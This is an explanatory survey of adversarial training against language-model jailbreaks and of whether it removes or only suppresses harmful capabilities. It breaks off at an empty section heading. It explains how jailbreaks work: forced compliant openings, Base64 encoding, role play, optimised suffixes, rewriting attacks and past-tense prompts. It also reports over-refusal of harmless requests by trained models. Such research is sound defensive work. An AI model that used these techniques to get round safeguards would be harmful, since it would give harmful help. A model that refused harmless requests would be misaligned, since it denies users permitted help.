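# Adversarial training as a defence against jailbreaks, and whether harmful capabilities survive it

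## Jailbreaks, adversarial training and what counts as removing a capability

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning system harder to fool. In language models, it is used to defend against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. Developers search for inputs that get harmful help out of the model, train the model to refuse them, and repeat the process. After many rounds, the model refuses more often, but it may still be able to do everything it could do before. Someone who finds a new kind of jailbreak, or obtains the model and retrains it, could then use the harmful capabilities that remain.

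### Where the harmful knowledge comes from

A chat model is first trained to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Its developer runs it over an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web, and adjusts its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting each next token (a word or piece of a word). To predict text well, the model has to learn what the text contains, so a corpus with chemistry textbooks, hacking forums and accounts of fraud gives it some ability in all of these areas, even though nobody intended to teach it crime. Developers could filter out the worst material beforehand, but in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) judged precise filtering at that scale impractical.

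Safety fine-tuning is done after pretraining. Developers show the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or have people or other models rate its answers, then adjust the weights to make the preferred answers more likely. The need for this has grown as models have become more capable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons.

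Lee and colleagues write that such training discourages a model from using its harmful capabilities on common inputs but leaves those capabilities intact. A record of refusals cannot show whether this is true, because the claim is about the model's internals.

### Why jailbreaks work

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two causes, and tested them on the leading chat models of early 2023.

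They called one of them competing objectives. A chat model has learned to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a request that sets these against each other. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4 refused to say which tools would cut down a stop sign, but answered when the request also told it to open its reply with a cheerful acceptance. The instruction about the opening looks harmless, so the model follows it, and in ordinary text a refusal is very unlikely to come after such an opening. GPT-4 answered 22% of 32 harmful requests when told to open with an acceptance, and 6% when told to open with a neutral greeting. Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the training objective. The objective used for InstructGPT, GPT-4's forerunner, includes terms that keep the model close to its pretrained version, so even safety training trades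 safety off against what the model learned earlier.

The other cause is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety fine-tuning does, so a model can have skills in areas where it never learned to refuse. Anthropic's Claude v1.3 refused the stop-sign question in plain English but answered it in Base64, a standard code that writes data as letters and digits. Across the 32 requests, the encoding worked on 38% for Claude and 34% for GPT-4. It worked on only 3% for the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly could not read the code, so greater ability made the other two models more vulnerable to this attack.

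Both explanations assume that the model still has the capability. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than the percentages suggest, because Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer as a success and did not grade its accuracy. They say the answers often looked informative and correct, but only as an impression.

Their results also show that training against known attacks can block those attacks while leaving a model vulnerable to others. Claude v1.3 had apparently been trained against harmful role play, and every role-play jailbreak failed on it. It even refused a harmless request in role-play form, an example of over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Yet an attacker who could try all 28 attacks in the study got answers to all 32 requests.

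The usual measure in such experiments is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, write it as

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} S_k$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts and $S_k$ is 1 if attempt $k$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. A judge, either a person or another model, decides each $S_k$ by asking whether the response fulfils the original harmful request. The number therefore depends on the judge, and it depends even more on the choice of attacks. Xu and colleagues found that 20 of 28 earlier benchmarks and surveys rely on it alone, and they warn that a defence can earn an excellent score by making the model produce safe-looking text of no use to anyone. A low rate means that these attacks, on these requests, mostly failed. To learn whether a defence extends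 further, testers keep back held-out attacks, of a kind that the training did not use.

### The min-max formula

Adversarial training can be written as a single optimisation problem. For language models, in slightly simpler notation than that of Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{x' \in A(x)} P_{\theta}\big(h(x,y)=1 \mid x'\big)\Big]$$

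Here, $x$ is a harmful request, and $A(x)$ is the set of all altered versions an attacker could make of it while keeping its intent. One such version is $x'$, and $y$ is the model's response to it. The function $h(x,y)$ equals 1 if $y$ gives the help requested in $x$ and 0 otherwise. The same prompt can produce different responses because a model picks its words partly at random. $P_\theta(h(x,y)=1 \mid x')$ is therefore the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives that help when prompted with $x'$.

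The inner step, $\max$, picks the altered request for which that chance is highest. The outer step, $\min$, changes the weights to lower this highest chance, averaged over all harmful requests ($\mathbb{E}_x$). This average is the attack success rate of a perfect attacker.

Nobody has a perfect attacker, so in practice an attack algorithm finds some $x'$ that breaks the current model. The outer step is then typically ordinary fine-tuning on a prescribed refusal $\bar{y}$, which lowers

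$$-\sum_t \log P_\theta(\bar{y}_t \mid x', \bar{y}_{<t})$$

Here $\bar{y}_t$ is the refusal's token at position $t$ and $\bar{y}_{<t}$ is the refusal's earlier tokens, so a lower sum means a more probable refusal. The weights have changed, so the old attacks may no longer be the strongest, and the next round starts with a new search.

Adversarial training came from image classification. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) credits Huang and colleagues with first posing the min-max problem in 2015. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues then made the method work against a wide range of attacks in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Their model for recognising handwritten digits kept more than 89% accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried.

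Adversarial training for language models differs from the earlier work on images in two ways. First, Mądry and colleagues could define the permitted alterations to an image exactly, as a small limit on how far any pixel may move, and a small loss over that whole set guarantees that no permitted attack succeeds. For language, the set $A(x)$ has no exact limits, since it includes paraphrases, other languages, codes, stories and methods no one has thought of yet. Second, an image classifier fails by making a mistake, such as classifying a 3 as an 8, which training corrects, but a chat model that answers a jailbreak accurately has made no factual mistake. Wei and colleagues write that jailbreaks are meant to elicit unsafe capabilities, whereas older attacks were meant to cause errors.

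The formula has no term for capability. Since $h$ is 0 both for a refusal and for a muddled reply that lacks the relevant knowledge, a model with full knowledge that always refuses reaches the same minimum as a model with none. Fine-tuning on refusals constrains the model even less. Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove that two models can have equal training loss even if one always returns to refusing after a reply begins with compliance and the other never does. Their proof lets the model's next-token probabilities vary independently from one context to another. Real networks share weights across contexts, so the proof shows only that the training objective doesn't determine this behaviour, and experiments are needed to find out what trained networks do.

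### Three outcomes with the same score

Suppose a model was pretrained on the service manual for the Corvane, an invented make of safe, and can explain how to open one without the combination. A tester uses 100 jailbreaks to request the method. Of these, 70 work before adversarial training and 2 work afterwards. At least three different models could produce the new score.

The first case is suppression, in which the model still has the method but has become much less likely to give it, whatever the wording. The second is hiding, in which the behaviour disappears on the tested inputs but persists on others. The model refuses everything that resembles the 100 jailbreaks but explains the method freely to someone who asks in a form the tester never tried. The word "hiding" doesn't imply intention, and a real model can show suppression on some inputs and hiding on others. The third case is removal,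 in which the model has lost the method and its two successes are lucky guesses from general knowledge of locks. Recovering a removed capability takes about as much effort as teaching it to a model that never had it.

Suppression and hiding both leave a latent capability, an ability that ordinary use does not show but that some intervention brings out. The invented model would come apart under further tests roughly like this:

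| Test | Suppression | Hiding | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original 100 jailbreaks | 2 succeed | 2 succeed | 2 succeed |
| A held-out kind of jailbreak | Few succeed | Many succeed | Almost none succeed |
| A search of the activations for the method | Traces likely | Traces likely | No traces |
| Brief retraining on other safe manuals | Method returns | Method returns | Method stays absent |

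Suppressing a capability can be a reasonable aim in itself. The survey *SoK* (2025), on deleting knowledge from language models, describes suppression as more pragmatic than complete erasure, which is hard to guarantee and may damage the model's other abilities. Confusion starts when people treat a score that suppression alone can achieve as evidence of removal. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, find this in research on unlearning (further training or editing meant to delete specific knowledge from a trained model), where many benchmarks count a failure to produce the reference answer as forgetting. A model that refuses every question would therefore score well on these benchmarks.

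### What testers can reach

A tester's access to the system determines which rows of the table they can fill in. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish black-box access, which allows only prompts and responses, from grey-box access to some internal information and white-box access to the whole system.

A tester who can only prompt a model can prove that a harmful capability survives by getting one accurate harmful answer, but no number of refusals proves that the capability is gone. Some refusals may come from the filters that commercial products often place around the model, and a tester cannot easily tell these from the model's own.

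A tester with access to a network's activations, the numbers its intermediate layers compute as it processes an input, can look for knowledge that doesn't appear in the output. This is worth doing because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out, two models with identical inputs and outputs may carry out radically different computations. A simple classifier trained on the activations can show that some information is present, but not that the model uses it. To show that, the tester has to alter the activations and check that the model's behaviour changes.

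A tester who has the model's weights can also compute which changes to an input would most raise the chance of compliance, which makes the search for jailbreaks far more efficient, or can alter the activations directly. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do the same. Changing a model's weights or activations directly is called tampering. Xu and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot fine-tune the model, so their attack success rates exclude some tampering by design.

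Retraining is the most thorough of these tests, and it does not always require access to the weights, because some companies sell fine-tuning as an online service. If a little retraining brings the capability back, it was probably never gone. But a model can also learn the capability from the retraining itself. A model that explains the Corvane safe after a week of training on it may have remembered the method or just learned it.

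Casper and colleagues add outside-the-box access, meaning access to documents, code and training data. When judging whether a capability has been removed, evaluators can use this access to establish whether the model was ever trained on the manual.

### The never-taught model as the standard

The way to separate remembering from learning is to give the same lessons to a model that never met the material. Lee and colleagues call such a model an oracle. Let $C(M)$ be the amount of retraining that a model $M$ needs to reach a fixed level of the harmful skill, under the most effective retraining the tester can find. Removal then means

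$$C(M_{\text{treated}}) \approx C(M_{\text{never taught}})$$

and a treated model that gets there much sooner still held something. The unit can be training steps or, as for Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tokens of fine-tuning text.

Matching answers do not show that a capability has been removed. Lee and colleagues trained a small model until its outputs almost perfectly matched those of an oracle, a model never trained on the unwanted material. The outputs matched even on that material, but the small model still relearned it much faster than the oracle learned it.

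"Never taught" also needs defining. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates undoing the effect of particular training examples from removing a whole behaviour. For a behaviour, the right comparison is a model trained without any instance of it, though the paper concedes that nobody may be able to list every instance in a real corpus. Deciding what the behaviour includes is also partly a policy choice. Yoon and colleagues, for example, ask whether forgetting how to make a bomb covers only step-by-step instructions or also the chemistry behind them. A model can also sometimes work out an answer it never saw from the rest of its training data. Removal in this sense therefore guarantees only that the model's earlier exposure to the material no longer helps a criminal, who may still find the model useful.

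To show that a capability is gone, a tester has to compare the model with one trained the same way but never taught the capability. Large commercial models seldom have such a counterpart, because making one means repeating the pretraining. Showing that a capability survived does not require this comparison, because a tester can recover it by retraining the model on examples that do not contain the answer.

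## Theory: behaviours made rare but not removed

Safety fine-tuning and adversarial training both move probability from harmful replies to refusals. Suppose a model explained how to open the Corvane safe in one reply out of three before training, and in one out of a billion afterwards. Ordinary users will almost never see the behaviour, but an attacker may still be able to produce it, depending on how easily a prompt can raise that probability again.

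Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, give the simplest version of the argument. They call training support-preserving if every reply that was possible before it remains possible afterwards:

$$P_{\theta}(y \mid x) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; P_{\theta'}(y \mid x) > 0$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the weights before training and $\theta'$ the weights after. Dutt and colleagues argue that much of today's safety training has this property, because it makes harmful replies less likely without removing the model's ability to write them. They conclude that a filter that can query the model only a limited number of times cannot be guaranteed to stop every harmful reply.

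Support preservation is real, but it proves little about capability. A language model computes the probability of each next token with a function that never returns exactly zero. Even a model that never saw the Corvane manual therefore gives the correct instructions some tiny probability, as it does every other string of words. Because the property holds with or without the knowledge, the useful quantities are the size of the probability and how fast it grows under a well-chosen prompt. Dutt and colleagues also tested real models behind filters and found that harmful replies never fell to zero. However, they identified harm by keywords, which cannot show whether a reply contains working instructions.

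### A model as a mixture of two parts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, work out how fast a prompt can raise the probability of a rare behaviour. They start from the fact that a model learns from many sources, some decent and some vile. In principle one can sort these sources into two groups and write the model as a mixture:

$$P = \alpha P_{-} + (1-\alpha) P_{+}$$

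The theory treats $P$, the probability that the model gives to a stretch of text when it has no prompt, as a mixture of an ill-behaved part $P_{-}$, with weight $\alpha$, and a well-behaved part $P_{+}$. Every sentence has a score for the behaviour being studied, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The ill-behaved part has an average score of $\gamma$ or lower for any prompt, where $\gamma$ is negative. In this picture, safety training makes $\alpha$ small.

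A prompt $s$ changes the balance between the parts. By the ordinary rule for updating probabilities, the odds that the model continues as its ill-behaved part are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_{-}(s)}{P_{+}(s)}$$

The left-hand fraction is the starting odds. The right-hand fraction compares how likely each part is to produce the prompt. If the prompt reads like something only the ill-behaved part would write, the odds shift towards that part.

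The speed of the swing depends on $\beta$, a measure of how distinguishable the two parts are. Each new sentence in text written by the ill-behaved part has some probability under $P_{-}$ and another under $P_{+}$. The parts are $\beta$-distinguishable if the logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second always averages more than $\beta$. Each further sentence then multiplies the odds in favour of the ill-behaved part by roughly $e^{\beta}$ or more, which is about 148 when $\beta$ is 5.

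Theorem 1 follows from these definitions. For any small $\varepsilon$, there exists a prompt of length

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

in sentences, after which the model's next sentence has an expected score below $\gamma+\varepsilon$, so the model behaves almost as badly as its worst part. The logarithms are natural ones. The term $\log(1/\alpha)$ is the lead that the well-behaved part starts with, and each sentence of the prompt removes at least $\beta$ of it. The other two terms carry the odds past even, to about 40 to 1 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1.

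Rarity gives little protection because it enters the formula through a logarithm. Making a behaviour a thousand times rarer adds 6.9 to the sum in brackets, which at $\beta=5$ adds 1.4 sentences to the guaranteed length. Wolf and colleagues prove similar results for two other defences. If the developer draws a thousand replies and shows only the best-behaved one, the guaranteed length also grows by 1.4 sentences. Placing a fixed instruction to behave well before the user's prompt adds an amount roughly proportional to the instruction's length.

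A rise in $\beta$ can outweigh a fall in $\alpha$. Wolf and colleagues give possible values of 18 to 30 for $\log(1/\alpha)$ and 5 to 20 for $\beta$, based on experiments on Meta's Llama models. The table uses the two ends of these ranges, with $\varepsilon=0.1$.

| | Common but hard to single out | Rare but easy to single out |
|---|---|---|
| $\log(1/\alpha)$ | 18 | 30 |
| Weight of the ill-behaved part | 1 in 66 million | 1 in 11 trillion |
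| $\beta$ | 5 | 20 |
| Guaranteed length | (18 + 2.3 + 1.4) / 5 = 4.3 sentences | (30 + 2.3 + 1.4) / 20 = 1.7 sentences |

The behaviour becomes about 160,000 times rarer, yet the length of prompt guaranteed to produce it falls from 4.3 sentences to 1.7. The pairing is illustrative, because Wolf and colleagues report the ranges but did not observe one model moving from the first column to the second.

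### Whether safety training makes rare behaviour easier to reach

They did find a sign that $\beta$ rises after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of safety fine-tuning based on people's ratings of answers. The ill-behaved part of a model can't be isolated, so they used a substitute, a copy of a Llama 2 model fine-tuned to express a bad attitude. They had the copy write text and fed it sentence by sentence to the original model. The faster the original's predictions approached the copy's, the higher the estimate of $\beta$. The estimate was between 1 and 2 for the pretrained model and about five times larger for the chat version, which had gone through RLHF. The same held for both attitudes they tested, "agreeableness" and "anti-immigration". They conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour both less probable and more distinguishable, but leave the question open.

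Some of the fivefold difference between the estimates for the chat model and the pretrained model may come from the format of the training statements. For the chat model, the copy used in the estimate learned from statements separated by the markers that divide a user's turn from the model's. These markers mean nothing to a pretrained model, so its copy learned from statements on separate lines. The estimate also depends on the method. Comparing the chat model directly with an ill-behaved copy gave a $\beta$ of about 20 for agreeableness, at least twice what the sentence-by-sentence test implies.

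The chat model did not break sooner than the pretrained model either. Wolf and colleagues sampled its replies after each sentence of the hostile text and sorted them by hand. It gave only good replies after one sentence, when the pretrained model was already giving bad ones, and broke after about three, close to the theory's prediction. So in this test RLHF lengthened the attack, at least at the start, even though it seemed to raise $\beta$.

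The theorem supports less than the table first suggests, because the length it gives is only an upper bound and shorter prompts may work. If a one-sentence jailbreak existed all along, the fall in the guaranteed length from 4.3 to 1.7 sentences made no difference to an attacker who knew it. The shortest working prompt could even have grown from one sentence to one and a half while the bound fell.

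The mixture is also a strong assumption. Any distribution can be split into two parts on paper, but the theorem needs an ill-behaved part that stays bad after every possible prompt and stays distinguishable from the other part however long the text grows. Wolf and colleagues show that the second condition can be loosened somewhat. Adversarial training may violate the first, because it makes bad behaviour rare when there is no prompt and also teaches the model to behave well after hostile prompts, which the theorem relies on. If that training generalised perfectly, no part of the model would stay bad after every prompt, and the theorem would not apply. The theorem therefore shows what follows if training only reduces the weight of the ill-behaved part and leaves it otherwise intact, but it cannot prove that adversarial training must fail.

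Wolf and colleagues' result is also limited as evidence about removal, because it concerns what a model can be made to do, and a behaviour can return without any particular knowledge behind it. The score is based on the model's next sentence, and the experiments tested attitudes that any fluent model can express. A model that begins to explain the Corvane safe has misbehaved, even if it invents every step.

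Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, claims more broadly that every set of guardrails has some prompt that will get past it. The proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. But the unprovable statement in Vassilev's proof concerns the length of the shortest program that outputs a given prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful. That statement would be just as unprovable if a guardrail blocked every prompt, and no jailbreak would get past such a guardrail, so the argument adds nothing to Wolf and colleagues' narrower one.

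### Risk on the training set and risk on all language

Models also fail on prompts that nobody engineered. Adversarial training can leave a model that resists elaborate attack strings but complies when someone puts the request in the past tense or translates it into another language. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, trace this to a difference between two averages. Let $\ell_{\text{rob}}(x,y;\theta)$ be the robust loss, meaning the worst loss the model suffers when an attacker may disturb the prompt $x$ within set limits and wants the harmful reply $y$. Then

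$$R_{\text{emp}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_{\text{rob}}(x_i,y_i;\theta), \qquad R_{\text{pop}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \tilde q}\big[\ell_{\text{rob}}(x,y;\theta)\big]$$

The empirical robust risk, $R_{\text{emp}}$, is an average over the $n$ examples in the training set. The population robust risk, $R_{\text{pop}}$, is an average over $\tilde q$, the distribution of harmful natural-language replies and the prompts that lead to them. Developers can directly lower only the empirical risk, and they hope that the population risk falls too.

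The inner step of the min-max formula searches the neighbourhood of each training prompt for the change that raises the loss most. A past-tense version of a harmful request may lie outside all of these neighbourhoods. If so, a stronger search around the same prompts will not find it, and the training loss can fall almost to zero while the model still answers the past-tense request. Training can therefore hide a behaviour without removing it. A larger training set would help, but earlier theory shows that robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning.

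Hu and colleagues' remedy is to train on prompts generated by a second model, one that can work backwards from a harmful reply to requests that might have produced it. Let $R_{\text{sur}}$ be the robust risk averaged over this surrogate distribution of prompts. They prove that

$$|R_{\text{pop}}(\theta)-R_{\text{sur}}(\theta)|\le 2M\varepsilon$$

$M$ is the largest size the robust loss can take, and $\varepsilon$ (unrelated to the one in Theorem 1) is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the distributions of generated and real prompts, averaged over harmful replies. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of prompts. If $M$ is 10 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the two risks differ by at most 1.

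The bound is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is small, which Hu and colleagues assume. Measuring $\varepsilon$ would require knowing the distribution of all real prompts, which the surrogate stands in for. $\varepsilon$ can be as large as 1, and at that value the bound permits any gap the loss allows. Capping the loss is easier, because a developer can clip it.

The bound also covers the average over everything the surrogate could generate, whereas real training uses a finite sample. Nor does it account for selection, and Hu and colleagues kept only the most effective prompts from their sample. Their results are still in the direction the theory suggests. When they raised the number of generated prompts per harmful behaviour from 1 to 16, the success rate of one strong attack fell from 54% to 22%.

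A deeper problem is that population risk is an average, and an attacker does not pick prompts at random. With a mismatch of 0.05, some family of prompts could make up 5% of the real prompts that elicit a harmful reply and none of the generated ones. Even a perfect surrogate would give little weight to a strange encoding that almost nobody uses. Hu and colleagues deliberately favour common prompts, which is sensible when training compute is limited, but someone looking for a jailbreak will try uncommon ones.

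### Theoretical results in favour of adversarial training

Some theoretical results are more encouraging about how well adversarial training generalises. One common jailbreak appends a suffix to a harmful request, a string of tokens that a search algorithm has chosen to make the model likely to comply. Longer suffixes give the attacker more options, but finding them during training takes a lot of time and compute. Adversarial training would therefore be less practical if a model had to train on suffixes as long as any that attackers might use.

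According to Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, it doesn't. They analysed a linear transformer, a one-layer simplification of the network behind language models. Its prompt consists of worked examples from a linear regression problem, each a point with its correct value, and the model has to predict the value of a new point. The attacker appends $L$ more examples and shifts each of them by a limited distance to spoil the prediction. For a model trained against $L_{\text{train}}$ shifted examples and attacked with $L_{\text{test}}$, the expected squared error is at most

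$$O(d)+O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right)+O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{L_{\text{test}}^2}{L_{\text{train}}^4}\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates in each point, $N$ is the number of clean examples, and $O(\cdot)$ hides constant factors. The lengths enter only through the last term, which stays the same if $L_{\text{test}}$ grows with the square of $L_{\text{train}}$. Doubling the training length therefore keeps the bound in place against attacks four times as long. Put the other way, resisting a suffix of length $L$ takes training on suffixes of a length proportional to $\sqrt{L}$. The hidden constants matter, so this is no promise that training on 10 tokens stops an attack of 100.

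Fu and colleagues then trained five chat models of 7 to 8 billion weights on suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with suffixes of up to 120. Training on just 20 tokens cut the success of suffix attacks by at least 30% in every setting and took 12 to 14 hours per model, compared with about 20 hours for 50 tokens. When the test used the same search algorithm as the training, the correlation between attack success and $\sqrt{L_{\text{test}}}/L_{\text{train}}$ was above 0.7 for every model. This is stronger evidence that attack success rises with test length and falls with training length than it is for the exact square root, since other ratios of the two lengths might also fit the data.

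Adversarial training generalises well across suffix lengths, but its protection carried over less evenly to attacks without a suffix. Training on 20-token suffixes halved the success rate of PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request in plain language, from 84% to 42% on the Vicuna model. Longer training suffixes did not reduce the rate further, and at 50 tokens it was 55%. On the same model, the success rate of an attack that wraps the request in fiction fell from 76% to zero.

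*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) extends the analysis to continuous adversarial training, which disturbs the numerical vectors representing the input words instead of the words themselves. This takes much less computation than searching for actual text, but the disturbed vectors usually match no real word, so it was unclear why a model trained on them should resist jailbreaks that people can type. Fu and Wang added a layer of such vectors to the linear transformer and proved that the bound on its error under attack falls as the permitted disturbance during training grows. Intuitively, swapping one word for another also moves a vector, so a model that tolerates large movements in all directions will tolerate many swaps.

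In both proofs, the attacker tries to cause an error, as with image classifiers, and the defended model outputs a number closer to the truth. Nothing in the regression task corresponds to a harmful answer that a model has learned but been trained not to give. The theorems therefore help explain why resistance to some attacks extends to others, but they don't address what happens to harmful knowledge.

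### The probability beneath a refusal

The theories above depend on how much probability a model still assigns to harmful behaviour, which researchers can partly measure in open-weight models. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) did so in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, testing four models on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. When the models were set to choose the most probable token at every step, all four had an attack success rate of 0%, so they were equally safe by the usual measure.

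Kapoor and colleagues then looked at other replies the models might have given. Starting from the request, they followed up to two of the most probable next tokens, did the same after each of those, and continued for eight tokens, giving at most 256 branches. Another language model judged whether the text at the end of each branch was harmful, and they added up the probabilities of the harmful branches. The total was 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.004 for each of two Qwen2.5 models and 0.211 for Mistral-7B, so models with identical scores differed by up to a hundredfold.

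Such differences matter because users can ask again and get a different reply. If a request has a 0.211 chance of getting a harmful opening, ten independent tries will produce at least one about 91% of the time. If the chance is 0.004, this falls to about 4%.

A behaviour that was improbable on the plain request could still be easy to bring out. Kapoor and colleagues put the same requests into 18 jailbreak templates and recorded the highest harmful probability that any template produced. The Qwen models went from 0.004 on the plain requests to about 0.91, overtaking Mistral at 0.782, while Llama reached only 0.144. This fits the central point of Wolf and colleagues' theorem, that how rare a behaviour is doesn't determine how easily a prompt can bring it out, though it doesn't test their formula.

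Sampled replies support the measure. Kapoor and colleagues sampled 100 replies for each of 540 combinations of request and template per model, and had a different model judge them. Combinations with a higher harmful probability in the tree tended to produce more harmful replies, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73. But the tree covers only the first eight tokens, or a few words, which can show that a reply has started to comply but not that the instructions to come are correct. A reply that starts to comply may still turn into a refusal. The tree also drops the less probable branches, so it misses some harmful openings.

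All four were ordinary instruction-tuned models, trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests but without the kind of adversarial training described here. Their scores show how much a refusal can conceal before that training. Testing whether adversarial training lowers the concealed probability would require building the same trees for one model before and after it, using both plain requests and jailbreaks left out of the training.

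## How language models are adversarially trained

To apply the min-max formula to a real model, a developer has to find inputs that break the current model, thousands of times over. This is quick for images because pixel brightness is a number. A computer can calculate the gradient (the direction of change that raises the loss fastest) and move every pixel a little in that direction. Text can't be changed by small amounts, because a model reads a prompt as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, with nothing halfway between two tokens. The developer therefore has to search through combinations of tokens to find the best suffix, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ different suffixes of 20 tokens.

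The best-known suffix search, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to pick out promising token swaps, then runs the model to see which ones work. A single attack takes hundreds of thousands of model evaluations, according to *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024).

Training methods also simplify the search objective. Estimating the probability of any harmful reply would require sampling and judging many replies, so in practice the search raises the probability of one chosen text, the target $\hat{y}$, which is often only the opening of a compliant answer. The methods differ mainly in where they apply the perturbation that makes this target more likely.

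### Attacks written in words

Early experiments trained models on a fixed list of harmful prompts, with poor results. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, instead updated the attacks throughout training. They named their method R2D2, for Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense. GCG needed 20 minutes to produce one attack on a model of 7 billion weights, so they kept a pool of attacks and improved them a little at a time:

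1. Fill a pool with 180 attack prompts, each paired with a target text.
2. Draw 8 prompts from the pool and improve each one with 5 steps of GCG against the current model.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the sum of three losses.
4. Go back to step 2, and after every 50 updates reset a fifth of the pool so that the attacks stay varied.

For an attack prompt $x'$, a target $\hat{y}$ and a fixed refusal $\bar{y}$, two of the losses are

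$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}}=-\log\big(1-P_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x')\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}}=-\log P_\theta(\bar{y}\mid x')$$

The third is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on harmless conversations, which keeps the model useful.

Mazeika and colleagues ran 500 training updates, using 4,000 improved attacks in total. Building them all from scratch would have taken about 1,300 hours on one high-end chip, whereas the whole training run took 128 chip-hours (16 hours on eight chips).

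The away loss falls as the target becomes less probable. It is 2.3 when the target has a probability of 0.9 and 0.01 when the probability is 0.01, so reducing the probability further barely lowers the loss. The toward loss falls as one particular refusal becomes more probable. A model can do well on both by learning to recognise what harmful requests look like, but it may learn to rely on the wrong features. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 model often refused harmless requests, such as one for a story, when they had the same grammatical form as the harmful requests in its training data.

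### Disturbing the input vectors

Continuous adversarial training (CAT) disturbs the vectors that represent a prompt's tokens, called embeddings. These can change by small amounts, so gradients work on them much as they do on pixels. Xhonneux and colleagues, who proposed the method, train as follows:

1. Take a harmful request $x$, a harmful target $\hat{y}$ and a refusal $\bar{y}$, which in their experiments was always the same short apology.
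2. Turn the request into its embeddings $E(x)$ and add a disturbance $\delta$. In ten gradient steps, adjust $\delta$ to make the harmful target as likely as possible, without moving any embedding further than a set distance.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss, with the disturbance still in place.
4. Repeat with new requests, searching for each disturbance afresh.

The permitted distance was 5 to 10% of the average size of an embedding, depending on the model. The loss for one harmful request, together with a harmless prompt $x_u$ and its good answer $y_u$, is

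$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAT}}=\underbrace{-\log P_\theta(\bar{y}\mid E(x)+\delta)}_{\text{toward}}+\underbrace{\log P_\theta(\hat{y}\mid E(x)+\delta)}_{\text{away}}\;\underbrace{-\log P_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)}_{\text{ordinary skill}}$$

Without the last term, a model could score well by refusing everything. Finding one attack took about 128 times less computation than in R2D2, and the whole training run took 299 times less.

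If the target's probability falls from one in a million to one in a billion, CAT's away loss falls by 6.9, while R2D2's hardly changes. CAT's loss has no lowest value, so the model could keep improving its score by making the target ever rarer, at the expense of everything else. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set cut-offs, past which further changes in a loss count for only a thousandth as much. They also tried R2D2's away loss, but none of the models they trained with it was both robust and useful.

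They proposed a variant, CAPO, that needs no harmless conversations because it compares the model with its own earlier self. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights before training. CAPO minimises

$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,\qquad h=\log\frac{P_\theta(\bar{y}\mid E(x)+\delta)}{P_{\theta_0}(\bar{y}\mid x)}-\log\frac{P_\theta(\hat{y}\mid E(x)+\delta)}{P_{\theta_0}(\hat{y}\mid x)}$$

Here $h$ measures how far training has shifted the model's preference from the harmful answer towards the refusal, and $\beta$ is a constant the developer chooses. If $\beta$ is 0.05, the loss reaches zero when $h$ is 10, which means the odds of the refusal against the harmful answer have risen about 22,000-fold. Any larger shift increases the loss. CAPO therefore trains the model towards a fixed change of preference and does not reward it for losing the ability to write the harmful answer.

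In their experiments, Xhonneux and colleagues froze the original weights and trained only low-rank adapters, small matrices whose output the network adds to its own. Removing the adapters restores the original model, with all its knowledge. This alone does not show whether the model can still use that knowledge with the adapters in place.

### Disturbing the intermediate layers

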